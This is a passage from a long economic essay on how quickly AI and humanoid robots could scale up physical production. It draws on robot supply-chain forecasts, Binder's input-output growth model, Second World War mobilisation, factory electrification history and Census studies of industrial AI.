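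Better hands would increase demand for reducers. Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and if other makers copied this, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. Tesla's hands have proved fragile, and Lambert reports that Tesla's suppliers struggle to maintain quality at higher volumes. But warehouse work and simple assembly may not require such hands, and better software has let some robots do precise work with plain grippers.

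Reducers are much easier to make than chips because they need precision in micrometres instead of nanometres and don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under current plans, which would support 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They think a 10-fold to 30-fold increase is plausible after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million a year.

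Some suppliers are already expanding that fast. *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that EYOU, a Shanghai firm, sold 95,000 complete robot joints in 2025 and expects to ship more than a million in 2026. If each joint contains one reducer, a million would equip 25,000 to 50,000 humanoids. The wider market is growing more slowly. *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Chinese sales of strain wave reducers were 3.8 billion yuan in 2025 and are expected to rise 26% to 4.8 billion in 2026. Falling prices may hide a larger increase in units. But *人形机器人爆发 谐波减速器国产替代加速* (中财网, 2026) summarises a broker's report that the Chinese maker Leaderdrive is building capacity for only another million a year. The world already makes about 12 million. Suppliers as a whole have not begun to prepare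 for a tenfold increase, and probably won't until they see the demand.

Trade restrictions could create shortages for some robot makers even if world supply is sufficient. From 29 December 2026, exporters in China will need licences to sell advanced legged robots abroad. The rules also cover joints and software (Stan 2026, *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools*). China's commerce ministry cites military uses such as reconnaissance and says it will approve applications that meet its requirements (Xinhua 2026, *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items*). Strict enforcement would hurt foreign robot makers most, because many of their potential suppliers are in China.

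### Forecasts for 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these limits into a forecast for the end of 2030, three years after their assumed shock. Firms would spend much of 2028 building factories, which would leave only about two years of fast production growth. They consider an output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several rounds of new factories open on time. More than 15 million would take unusually good luck and probably simple robots without dexterous hands.

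Forecasts that don't assume a shock are much lower. IDC (2026) expects shipments of just over 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030. The research firm Omdia expects more than a million advanced robots a year by the early 2030s, according to Fortune (2026).

Benjamin Todd is far more optimistic. In 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?*, he points out that a humanoid contains about a tenth as much material as a car, and expects costs to fall by 20% with each doubling of production. He concludes that manufacturers could make a billion robots a year within five years by converting existing factories, mainly car plants. The world makes roughly 90 million vehicles a year, which together weigh about as much as a billion humanoids. This shows that steel and floor space are available, but not that the scarcest parts are. A billion humanoids of Denain and Rivière's design would need six billion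 planetary reducers, which is 2,000 times current output, and car plants don't make them.

Money would not be the main obstacle to reaching Denain and Rivière's upper figure of ten million robots. At the $30,000 per robot that Binder assumes, they would cost $300 billion, less than the five largest American investors in AI infrastructure spent on capital projects in 2025. If the robots worked almost around the clock, they could work as many hours as about 40 million full-time workers. Li and Bye estimate that chips shipped by the end of 2027 could run AI agents equivalent to 140 to 700 million full-time workers, which is several times more and three years earlier. Physical automation would therefore lag well behind office automation even if robot production reached the upper figure.

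### When robots build more robots

Denain and Rivière leave out the possibility that robots will help to build more robots. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examine it in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They estimate how quickly robots and other machines could double in number if AI controlled them as well as people control their own bodies and physical technology stayed at today's level. Their two methods both give a doubling time of roughly one year.

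One method compares the value of factories with the value of what they produce. In 2022, American manufacturers had $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added $2.6 trillion of value, so they would need about two years to produce capital worth as much as they already had. Davidson and Hadshar note that this figure leaves out the cost of labour, but they think autonomous factories could more than make up for that by running day and night. It also leaves out the time needed to build complex factories, which they consider minor because firms can finish very ambitious ones in less than a year. AI management might also cut the time by a factor of two to four. They adjust the estimate to a year or less.

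The unadjusted figure of two years ignores compounding. If new capital starts producing immediately, the stock doubles in 1.4 years. But the figure also leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply manufacturers, which would have to double too. Binder's input-output calculation includes them and gives a doubling time of 13 months for an economy that reinvests everything, runs round the clock and takes a year to build a factory. This is only partly independent support, because Binder was one of two people who suggested the method to Davidson and Hadshar.

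Davidson and Hadshar's other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. They assume that a robot would do six times as much work, because it would work day and night for three times the hours and get twice as much done per hour, and so would earn $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

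They consider a doubling time of five months too short because a robot's price today covers only a small part of the factory's cost. If owners normally spread that cost over ten years, each robot's share becomes ten times as large when the number of robots doubles in one year. With a two-year doubling time, the share is five times as large, but each robot also has almost five times as long to earn money as it would under the five-month estimate. This moves the estimate to between one and two years. Free AI labour for design and management might then halve the cost of a robot, bringing the estimate back to about a year.

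Forethought is right to give this second method less weight. A worker's wage depends on the equipment they use, which is worth about $390,000 per American worker by Erdil and Besiroglu's figures. The first robots could use equipment that people already have, but later ones would need their own or would earn much less.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate in their main text that the first doublings would take on the order of a year, but they conclude with "a few years" in the appendix. They note that output of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years when demand was high. A doubling time of one to three years is a fair reading of their evidence, and the shorter end depends on large gains from AI management.

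### Why the two estimates differ

Denain and Rivière's forecast implies faster doubling, even though people do all the work. Going from 200,000 humanoids a year to between 1.5 and 3 million in three years requires a doubling every 9 to 12 months. Reaching 5 to 10 million in the same period requires a doubling every 6 to 8 months.

This is possible because the robot industry is so small that it can take over buildings from car makers, hire workers from other firms and buy steel and electricity without noticeably affecting total supply. Forethought's estimate applies to a later stage, when robots have to produce the factories, mines and power stations as well as more robots. That growth can continue long after the industry has taken all it can from the rest of the economy.

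The estimates also differ on who manages the work. Forethought expects AI to direct human workers well before robots can replace them, and suggests this could raise physical output about tenfold. The tenfold figure multiplies a doubling from better individual work, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office workers moving to manual jobs. The tripling assumes that AI could raise average firms to the level of the best, but the best firms' advantage may come partly from better equipment or products. Still, even a fraction of this gain would let people build robots faster than Denain and Rivière expect.

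Robots that only replaced assembly workers would do little to speed up production at first. Making ten million humanoids a year would take fewer than a million factory workers even at Agility's staffing ratio, and people can fill those jobs. Robots would help more by building factories round the clock and making reducers and machine tools, because those steps cause the delays. Denain and Rivière expect such help to shorten their timelines after the first few waves of production.

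The human-run phase therefore mostly determines when self-sustaining growth starts, and has little effect on how fast that growth can be. An output of 1.5 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030 is less than three doublings short of 10 million. If the number of robots then doubles every year, the slower start delays growth by less than three years.

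## Shifting the economy from consumer goods to machinery and energy

A small robot industry can grow by taking over car plants and buying steel that other firms would have used, but the whole economy cannot expand this way because every industry needs more machines, buildings and power at once. In a rich country, the industries that supply these are small. The table, from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, compares today's mix of US output with the mix that would allow the fastest growth.

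| Industry | Increase in share | Share of output today | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 16-fold | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals, such as steel | 11-fold | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 6.4-fold | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 5.8-fold | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Construction | 4.1-fold | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Motor vehicles | 3.4-fold | 1.8% | 6.2% |

Together, these six industries make up about 10% of output today and would make up 62% in a fast-growing economy. Robot factories and data centres would add only another 2%. The shares use today's prices, which would change a great deal, so the relative increases are a better guide.

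More money does little to speed up the start of this shift. If investors doubled their orders for machinery overnight, machine makers already working near capacity would deliver about as many machines as before and charge more for them. To produce more, they would need new factories, which would also need machines.

The machinery industry has to use much of its early output to expand itself. Suppose it has 100 machines, each of which can make one new machine a year, and nothing wears out. If it sends everything it makes to power companies, they receive 400 machines in four years. If it keeps its output for the first three years, it grows to 800 machines and can send the power companies 800 in the fourth year. They get twice as many, but none for the first three years. Over two years, they would receive 200 machines whether the industry kept its first year's output or sent it to them.

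### Growing an automated sector from a small start

Binder first estimates the length of the transition with a model that ignores the mix of industries. An automated sector has capital K and reinvests everything it produces, so it grows at the frictionless rate g. The existing economy produces a constant output Y each year and contributes a fraction i of it to the automated sector. The sector's capital therefore grows by

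dK/dt = gK + iY

If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after t years is

K = (iY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the existing economy. Let κ (the Greek letter kappa) be the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output. The sector then needs capital of κY. Setting K equal to κY and solving for t gives the first doubling time:

t = ln(1 + gκ/i)/g

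With g = 0.6, κ = 3 and i = 13%, the term in brackets is 1 + 1.8/0.13, or 14.8. Its logarithm is 2.70, and dividing by 0.6 gives a first doubling time of 4.5 years. The table shows this time in years for other values, all with κ = 3.

| Share of existing output contributed (i) | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 0.8 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 9.8 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
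| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 6.8 |

The size of the contribution matters much less than the growth rate g, because g also determines how long every later doubling takes. With g = 0.6, cutting the contribution from 13% to 0.1%, a factor of 130, makes the first doubling less than three times as long, because the automated sector soon produces more new capital than it receives. It reaches that point after ln(2)/g years, or about 14 months in this case, whatever the size of the contribution.

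Binder treats 13% as the upper limit for i, because that is the share of US output that private investors spend on buildings, equipment and housing. But most of this investment replaces worn-out capital. If investors diverted all of it, the existing economy would shrink, whereas the formula assumes it stays constant. A contribution of 5% is more realistic and lengthens the first doubling by 1.5 years.

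The value of κ is off in the other direction. Three years roughly fits the whole US economy, including its houses. A sector that grows at 0.6 a year by reinvesting its output can hold capital worth at most 1/0.6, or 1.7, years of its output. With κ = 1.7 and i = 5%, the first doubling takes 5.1 years. The two corrections largely cancel, so Binder's own estimate of about five years looks reasonable.

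### Binder's 71-industry model

The simple formula treats all investment as interchangeable, so money that now builds houses could buy turbines instead. Binder's fuller model divides the US economy into 71 industries and starts from their actual capacity. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its capacity, and total output of each good must cover what other industries use up, the replacement of worn-out capital, household consumption and new investment.

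Binder assumes that households consume exactly what they do today, foreign trade stays the same, and every industry keeps its 2017 production methods, except that robots and computing replace workers. The planner aims to make the economy as large as possible by a distant date, using the mix of industries that grows fastest.

A different goal would hardly change what a planner should do in the early years. According to the *turnpike theorem*, a planner with enough time should first move the economy to the mix of production that grows fastest, whatever goods the planner ultimately wants, and switch to making those goods only near the end. Drivers on a long journey similarly take the motorway even if it is not the most direct route.

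Machinery and metals double within months, because these industries are small and the planner can give them a large share of new capital. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, which supply electricity and other energy, are the slowest of the industries that growth depends on, because they are already large and need a lot of capital per unit of output. Binder uses utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size, since all production needs energy.

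| Use of equipment | Maximum growth rate per year | Utilities reach 2 times today's output | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in current operations | 0.53 | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Round the clock, with realistic downtime | 0.71 | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

The first doubling is much slower than the later ones. With current use of equipment, utilities take 4.3 years to double the first time, 1.9 years the second and 1.5 years the third. If the economy already had the right mix, each doubling would take 1.3 years. Free labour would shorten the first doubling only from 4.3 years to 4.1, so the price of robots explains little of the slow start.

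Growing at 0.71 a year, an economy that started with the right mix would reach eight times its initial energy output in 2.9 years. Binder's planner takes 4.9 years, so changing the mix adds about two years, or almost four with current use of equipment. Both delays barely change between the second and third doublings, so the shift postpones fast growth without lowering the eventual rate.

Growth during the delay may not be explosive. If energy output first doubles in 4.3 years, it grows by an average of 17% a year, far faster than today but well below 30%. With round-the-clock operation, growth averages 33% a year.

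Construction lags lengthen the transition. Binder assumes that all new capital has the same average delay between spending and first use, and that operation is round-the-clock. The table shows how long utilities take to double and then double again.

| Highest share of output that can be invested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above about 70% | 2.4 years, then 1.4 | 4.1, then 1.9 | 5.6, then 2.2 |
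| 50% | 2.6, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then more than 3.3 |

A half-year lag lengthens the first doubling by 1.5 to 1.7 years because the lag recurs at successive stages. Machine makers must first build their own factories, then equip steelworks and turbine makers, which then supply the power stations. The model also starts with no projects under way, so no new capital comes into use during the first half-year. A real economy would have some plants close to completion, so Binder's figures are slightly pessimistic in that respect.

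With a half-year lag and 50% of output invested, utilities double in 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. Binder summarises this as electricity generation doubling in about four years and then again in two.

### How much saving helps

Raising the investment limit from 30% to 50% shortens the first doubling by about a year. Raising it above 70% has almost no effect, because the planner cannot invest that much at first while household consumption stays at today's level. The invested share passes 60% only by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth, so a 70% limit hardly matters until the first doubling is nearly complete.

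Even if households gave up more consumption, much of it, such as restaurant meals and haircuts, would be of little use for making machine tools. Once investment is using all the available goods that factories need, growth depends on how fast the industries that make those goods can expand.

Very low savings are a more serious problem. If people consume 80% of output, utilities still double in just under six years with round-the-clock operation and no lags, but that is more than twice as long as with high savings. Binder finds that within a few years, households consume more in an economy that invests 60% to 80% of its output than in one that invests little.

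Binder does not predict how much people would save, because rivalry between countries could push savings up, while attractive new consumer goods or fear of a catastrophe could push them down. Households might also refuse to wait before consuming more, but they cannot all increase their consumption immediately, because some industries have no output left after meeting current consumption. In one of Binder's cases, letting consumption start growing after a year lengthens the first doubling from 2.4 years to about 3.2.

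Scrapping or converting existing capital saves at most a few months. The US has roughly $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, much of it in industries that a fast-growing economy would need less of, such as housing, shops and health care. But most of these assets produce things people still want, and houses are poorly suited to use as factories. Postponing purchases of durable goods also has a negligible effect, because they make up less than 2% of consumption in Binder's data.

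Conversion looks more useful in individual industries. Denain and Rivière found that car plants can switch to a new product in 6 to 10 months. But in Binder's mix, the vehicle industry itself has to grow faster than the rest of the economy, so it has little capacity to spare.

### How the assumptions affect the result

Binder assumes that AI and robots can do every job from the first day, which makes the transition look too short. People would have to staff many of the new factories until there were enough robots, and Binder himself expects that factory employment might rise during the boom. Gradual automation would also bring less growth at first. Jones and Tonetti find that in past automation the productivity of capital rose at least five percentage points a year faster than labour and general productivity combined. Machines improved quickly, but people still had to do the tasks that had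 not been automated.

However, an economy close to full automation would probably have started this shift already, which Binder expects to shorten the transition. Current AI investment contributes only partly to the shift. It expands data centres and their power supply, but data centres make up 0.5% of the fastest-growing mix, compared with 17% for machinery.

The planner also has perfect foresight, whereas real machine makers may hesitate to build factories for customers that do not yet exist. This is another reason to expect a slower start than Binder's.

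Markets might not begin the transition at all. *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”* (Caballero, 2026) models an economy in which AI capital shifts income towards owners who save a large share of it. Their savings lower interest rates, which can sustain a much larger stock of capital. But if the economy starts with little capital, rational investors do not value capital highly enough to build up that larger stock. A temporary wave of optimism has to raise valuations first. In the model, the benefits can last even if share prices later fall. An economy could therefore have everything Binder's planner needs and still not invest enough, unless investors became unusually hopeful or a government stepped in.

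Assuming fixed production methods, by contrast, biases the growth estimate downward. Today's methods save on labour, which would become cheap, and use a lot of durable equipment, which would become scarce. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that better use of existing and older methods could raise the maximum growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. Removing only the offices, services and equipment that human workers need would raise the rate from 0.68 to 0.88.

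Most of these improvements require new or rebuilt plants, so they would shorten the later doublings more than the first. Some are also speculative. The estimate of 1 to 2 depends partly on how much cheaper and less durable machines could become, which nobody has tested on an industrial scale.

Energy is an exception, because assuming that today's methods continue overstates growth after the first few years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's recoverable oil. Coal would last much longer but would do enormous damage to the climate. Running the economy on nuclear power instead, at the costs expected for 2030, would lower the maximum growth rate from 0.79 to 0.50, while using solar panels and four-hour batteries would lower it to 0.45. Unlike the change in the mix of industries, the switch to clean energy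 would lower the growth rate permanently unless clean energy became cheaper.

Binder leaves out order queues, which matter most for power supply. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports that large transformers take two to four years to arrive and that new high-voltage lines routinely take seven to ten years or more, including permits and lawsuits. Assuming a half-year lag for every industry is therefore least realistic for power supply, which already takes the longest to double.

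Price surges could help or hinder growth. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the price of physical goods at first. Higher prices would encourage owners to restart idle factories. They would also force some households to consume less than the model allows, leaving more steel and building work for investment. But in a market, scarce machines go to whoever pays most, and other buyers might use them in ways that add more to growth.

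Rising prices could also turn voters against the build-out. In Binder's basic model, households get nothing extra for years while machinery output multiplies. He accepts that regulation would slow the build-out, but argues that factories would move to more permissive states or countries. That argument is more convincing for the long run than for the first doubling, when most of the useful factories and power stations are in populated places with existing regulations. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is.

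The model's 71 industries are also too broad to show smaller bottlenecks. Binder's planner can use any machinery capacity to make any machinery, but an air conditioner factory cannot immediately start making precision machine tools. With round-the-clock operation, the model has about 20 million robots in use by the fourth year. That roughly fits Denain and Rivière's more optimistic forecasts, but only if suppliers of parts such as reducers expand just as quickly.

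Four to five years looks optimistic for the first doubling. Slow automation, hesitant investors and waits for power equipment would all delay early growth, and better production methods would help mainly later.

### American industry in the Second World War

The United States changed its mix of output very quickly in the Second World War. The economic historian Alexander Field dates most of the change to the two years after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. By the time of the attack, the country had done barely 5% of its real defence spending from 1940 to the end of the war (Field, 2025, *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*), and had built only one in 12 of its 300,000 wartime aircraft. Economic mobilisation peaked in November 1943, and in 1944 roughly 40% of manufacturing output was munitions.

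*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) reports that government spending on goods, services and investment rose from 9% of GDP at the start of the war to 44% in 1945. The share left for private consumption, private investment and net exports therefore fell from 91% to 56%. By 1948, the government's share had fallen to 16%. The economy made these two large shifts within a decade and without robots.

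Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets, two leading economists of the time, estimated that the US lacked the capacity to meet President Roosevelt's target of 50,000 aircraft. Ilzetzki notes that the industry built about twice that number in 1944 alone.

This supports Binder's claim that an economy can change what it makes within a few years. But US productive capital grew far more slowly than his model requires. Field estimates that manufacturing capital grew by 6.75% a year between 1941 and 1948, compared with a maximum growth rate of 53% to 71% in the 71-industry model. The government paid for much of the expansion. Its factories and equipment were worth about 8% as much as privately owned manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50% as much in 1944.

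Most of the extra output, such as bombers, also could not be used to expand production further, whereas Binder's planner uses each year's machines to make more machines. Wartime America is good evidence that workers and factories can switch products quickly, but not that heavy industry can double every year or two.

American plants did not run round the clock either. Ilzetzki measures the hours aircraft plants worked as a share of what they could have worked if every hour of the week had been as busy as the main shift. In the median plant, this share rose from a normal level of about 35% to a peak of 52% at the end of 1942, equivalent to 87 fully staffed hours a week. Binder's shorter estimate for the first doubling, 2.4 years, assumes much heavier use from the start, when people would still have to work most of the night shifts. His 4.3-year estimate, which assumes current levels of use,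 is therefore the safer guide until robots are plentiful.

The war also shows what can go wrong when a planner lacks perfect foresight. Machine tools were already rationed before Pearl Harbor, while consumers and most producers could still buy what they liked. During 1942, according to Field, shortages became widespread, firms hoarded materials, and production repeatedly stopped and started. The US government had far more power over industry than any peacetime government, but it still could not get every part to the right factory on time.

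### Whether the conversion made factories more or less productive

Binder assumes that factories stay equally productive while the economy changes. Economists disagree about whether this was true during the war. *Productivity* here means output for a given amount of labour and capital, so it can fall even while total output grows rapidly.

Field's 2022 book argues that US manufacturing became less productive during the Second World War. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that productivity fell by 5.1% a year between 1941 and 1945, and by 1.4% a year between 1941 and 1948. It had risen by about 3% a year between 1929 and 1941. Productivity was about 18% below its 1941 level in 1945 and about 9% below it in 1948.

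Field blames the sudden change in products. Firms had to make things they had little experience with, while the war cut off supplies of natural rubber and, on the East Coast, some petroleum. They learned to build tanks and bombers more cheaply, but much of that knowledge lost its value when they stopped building them.

Ilzetzki finds the opposite in aircraft factories. He used monthly reports from 61 plants on the hours of work that went into each type of aircraft. However, the government may have given more orders to plants that were already improving. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, who commented on an early draft in *Discussion* (2021), noted that cause and effect could run in every direction.

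Ilzetzki solved this by using changes in military strategy. When commanders wanted more bombers, for example, orders rose at all bomber plants, whether or not each plant was becoming more efficient. He predicted each production line's orders from the output of the same broad type of aircraft at other plants. A 1% increase in demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent within a year.

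The gains were 60% to 100% larger in plants that had already been using their capacity heavily. Ilzetzki calls this *learning by necessity*. A plant with spare capacity can meet new orders by running longer, but a stretched plant has to find a better way of working. Busy plants moved from near-handmade production to assembly lines, subcontracted more work and did more to reduce absenteeism. The version published in 2024 reaches the same conclusion.

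Ilzetzki and Field could both be right, because they measure different things. Ilzetzki follows one aircraft model at one plant, so he sees workers getting better at a job but not what the plant lost by switching to it. Field compares the whole of manufacturing before and after. He gives the example of a factory that stops making B-24 bombers, installs new tools and starts on the B-29. Costs fall steadily during each production run but jump at the changeover, so average productivity over the whole period can still fall.

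Field's estimate has weaknesses of its own. Munitions had no market price, so it is hard to value wartime output. A B-29 cost about three times as much as a B-24, and the fall in productivity looks smaller if the B-29 was also a much better aircraft. Field puts more trust in his comparison of 1941 with 1948, when factories mostly made civilian goods. But by 1948 some of the capital in his figures was specialised war equipment with little peacetime use, and idle equipment lowers measured productivity even if the working factories are efficient. The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced by the argument.

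Other evidence also suggests that abrupt conversion is costly. Field cites a 1946 government study that found lower labour productivity in American manufacturing in 1919 than in 1914. He also cites research by Ramey and Shapiro (1998) on the Korean, Vietnam and Reagan military build-ups, in which manufacturing productivity fell in the first years after defence spending rose.

Even a modest loss of output would slow an automated economy's growth, because growth depends on what is left after replacing the materials and equipment used up in production. In the simple economy used to illustrate Binder's growth rate, $100 worth of plant produces $120 of goods a year, of which $60 is left for new plant. If output falls by 10% with the same inputs, only $48 is left and the economy grows a fifth more slowly. A loss of that size throughout the first doubling would make it take roughly a quarter longer,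 or about an extra year in Binder's 4.3-year case.

The loss should fade faster than it did in wartime. American factories retooled for weapons and then, a few years later, for civilian goods. An automated economy would go on making machines after its initial shift, so its factories could keep using what they had learned. They would lose some of that advantage if AI redesigned the machines every few months.

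## Reorganising firms and work around AI

A new technology often does little for a firm until the firm reorganises its work around it. An insurer might use AI to read claims in seconds, but customers will wait just as long if every claim still goes to a manager who can approve 20 a day. The insurer has to decide which claims need a manager, put its records into a form the AI can use, and retrain its staff. The economic historian Paul David (2000) argues in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that a major technology also requires new buildings, skills, regulations and habits, and that these changes typically take decades.

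### How factories switched to electricity

In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel usually drove every machine. It turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts ran from the shafts down to the machines (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned even when only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

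Factories began using electric motors to drive machinery in about 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In some textile mills, a single motor drove more than 1,000 looms. Mills could get power from a distant river or coal depot, but the factory floor stayed the same. Later, many firms gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The biggest change was *unit drive*, in which every machine had its own motor.

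Unit drive let engineers arrange machines in the order materials passed through them. David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that firms could also use lighter, single-storey buildings, because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts. Materials moved faster, and one department could change its equipment without stopping the others.

The large productivity gains came about four decades after the first electric motors. Motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1900, just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades before the 1920s, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. By Devine's figures, factories produced 64% more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5% fewer hours of work and only 8% more capital.

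David explained in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that the delay occurred because firms had little reason to replace factories that still worked. Suppose an old factory spends $80 on labour, power and materials for each unit it makes. A new electric factory would spend $60, plus $30 to cover the cost of building it. The owner has already paid for the old factory, so keeping it is $10 a unit cheaper, even though the new one would be cheaper to run. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes David's further point that architects and engineers had to work out the new approach for many kinds of factory.

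AI could give owners a much stronger reason to rebuild. If AI and robots cut the new factory's running costs to $40 a unit, its full cost would be $70, and the owner should replace the old factory at once. The forty-year delay is therefore a poor guide to a technology that saves much more than electricity did.

The boom in the 1920s had other causes besides better factory design. Electricity from central power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914, partly because utilities had escaped regulation by town governments. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright think the combination of electrification and a new approach to hiring and keeping workers made the decade exceptional.

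Newer research suggests that factories benefited soon after they electrified. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, in *Powering Up Productivity*, compared industries with different energy needs before electrification, in counties at different distances from early hydroelectric plants. They found that labour productivity rose quickly and stayed higher, and that organisational changes soon followed. Damron, in *Gains from factory electrification*, found that North Carolina manufacturers that electrified between 1905 and 1926 raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not.

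These findings fit with a long national delay if most factories switched late but gained quickly once they did. In that case, the history of electricity is mainly evidence that firms can take decades to adopt a technology, and weaker evidence that reorganising a single firm takes that long.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can make a firm look less productive than it is. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that firms using a major new technology also invest in intangible assets, such as redesigned processes and staff skills. National accounts record the cost of this work but leave out much of what it creates. Official figures therefore understate productivity growth while firms are building these assets, and overstate it when the assets start to raise output. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, like a J.

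Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $200,000 of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods to redesign processes, organise data and train colleagues. This work creates assets worth $4 million, the value of the goods they would otherwise have made. In the third year, all 100 return to production and the new processes raise output by 25%. Upkeep and a normal return on the assets cost 20% of their value, or $0.8 million a year.

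| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | From year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced per year | $20 million | $18 million | $25 million |
| Measured output per worker | $200,000 | $180,000 | $250,000 |
| Yearly output with intangible assets counted | $20 million | $20 million | $24.2 million |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises to 25% above its starting level. When the new assets are counted, productivity never falls and ends 21% higher.

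Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate that counting intangible assets related to computers and software would have raised the level of measured US productivity by 15.9% at the end of 2017. An earlier version of the paper (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) put the figure at 11.3% for the end of 2004. The correction therefore added only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth between those dates. Official figures may miss some of the benefits of AI, but an error of that size could not hide explosive growth.

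Even with better statistics, firms would lose output while they reorganise. The ten workers in the example would still spend two years not making goods, and the firm would lose more output if the changeover also spoiled materials or stopped production lines.

### AI in American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) believe they have found that kind of real loss in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. They used two sets of Census Bureau data, one covering about 28,500 manufacturing plants in 2021 and the other about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2017. The AI they studied predated ChatGPT and included machine vision and systems for predicting sales or equipment failures. In 2021, about 23% of plants used some AI, but they used it in only about 8% of production.

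McElheran and her co-authors compared plants of similar size, age, equipment, management and use of other software. Well-run firms might be more likely to adopt AI, so simply comparing users with non-users could mislead. Plants that used one standard deviation more AI, a measure of how much plants typically differ in their AI use, were 1.3% less productive.

The survey asked managers what had prevented or delayed their use of AI. Plants whose managers did not mention a lack of AI expertise used slightly more AI than those whose managers did. If this answer is related to productivity only through AI use, comparing the two groups separates AI's effect on these plants from how productive they already were. On that assumption, one standard deviation more AI use lowered productivity by about 44% and yearly profits by $11 million, roughly the average plant's entire profit.

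McElheran and her co-authors do not think typical users lost that much. The estimate applies to the about 3% of plants in the sample that adopted AI only because they had the expertise. These plants kept less of their information in digital form than the average plant, which probably made AI harder to use well.

Even for these plants, the 44% loss is uncertain. Plants whose managers did not mention a lack of expertise had 6% lower output per worker but used only 0.08 standard deviations more AI. Attributing the whole gap to such a small difference in AI use produces a very large effect. This may exaggerate the loss, because managers may notice that they lack expertise only when they seriously try to use AI, and those who try may run better plants for other reasons.

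The researchers tested for this problem in single-plant firms and in workshops that make small custom orders. In both groups, the answer about expertise predicted neither AI use nor productivity. This is reassuring, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a 6% gap in either group. Even if the method is sound, the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 13% to 65%.

A third method was to follow the same firms from 2012, when almost none used AI, to 2017. Productivity fell by about 2% for each standard deviation of AI use. A loss of 1% to 2% is therefore the better estimate for a typical early user.

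Older firms did worse with AI. The 2012–2017 results imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use raised productivity by about 3% at a five-year-old firm, but lowered it by 2% at a 25-year-old firm and 4% at a 50-year-old one. The estimated effect was zero at about 13 years old. Firms that focused on entering new markets lost less productivity than others.

About half of the loss at older plants seems to have come from abandoning good management practices. After these plants adopted AI, fewer of their shop-floor workers reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. The plants may have lost workers' knowledge of recurring faults along with these routines.

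McElheran and her co-authors attribute the losses to costly adjustment, not just to unmeasured investment, because they also find other signs of disruption. Using the same method that gave the 44% loss, they estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use raised unfinished goods by $2.9 million and the number of robots by about half, and cut employment by about 43%. Plants may have kept more unfinished goods in case the new systems stopped a production line. These estimates share the weaknesses of the 44% figure and apply to the same small group of plants.

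Firms that used AI in 2017 and survived until 2021 grew faster than other firms over those four years. For each standard deviation of AI use, employment grew by an extra 0.8%, sales by 0.5% and sales per worker by 0.3%. Growth had picked up after the dip, but the gain in sales per worker was much smaller than the earlier 2% loss, so the average user had probably not recovered by 2021. These figures, which leave out firms that closed, don't show that AI had benefited most firms overall.

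### What firms have gained from AI by 2026

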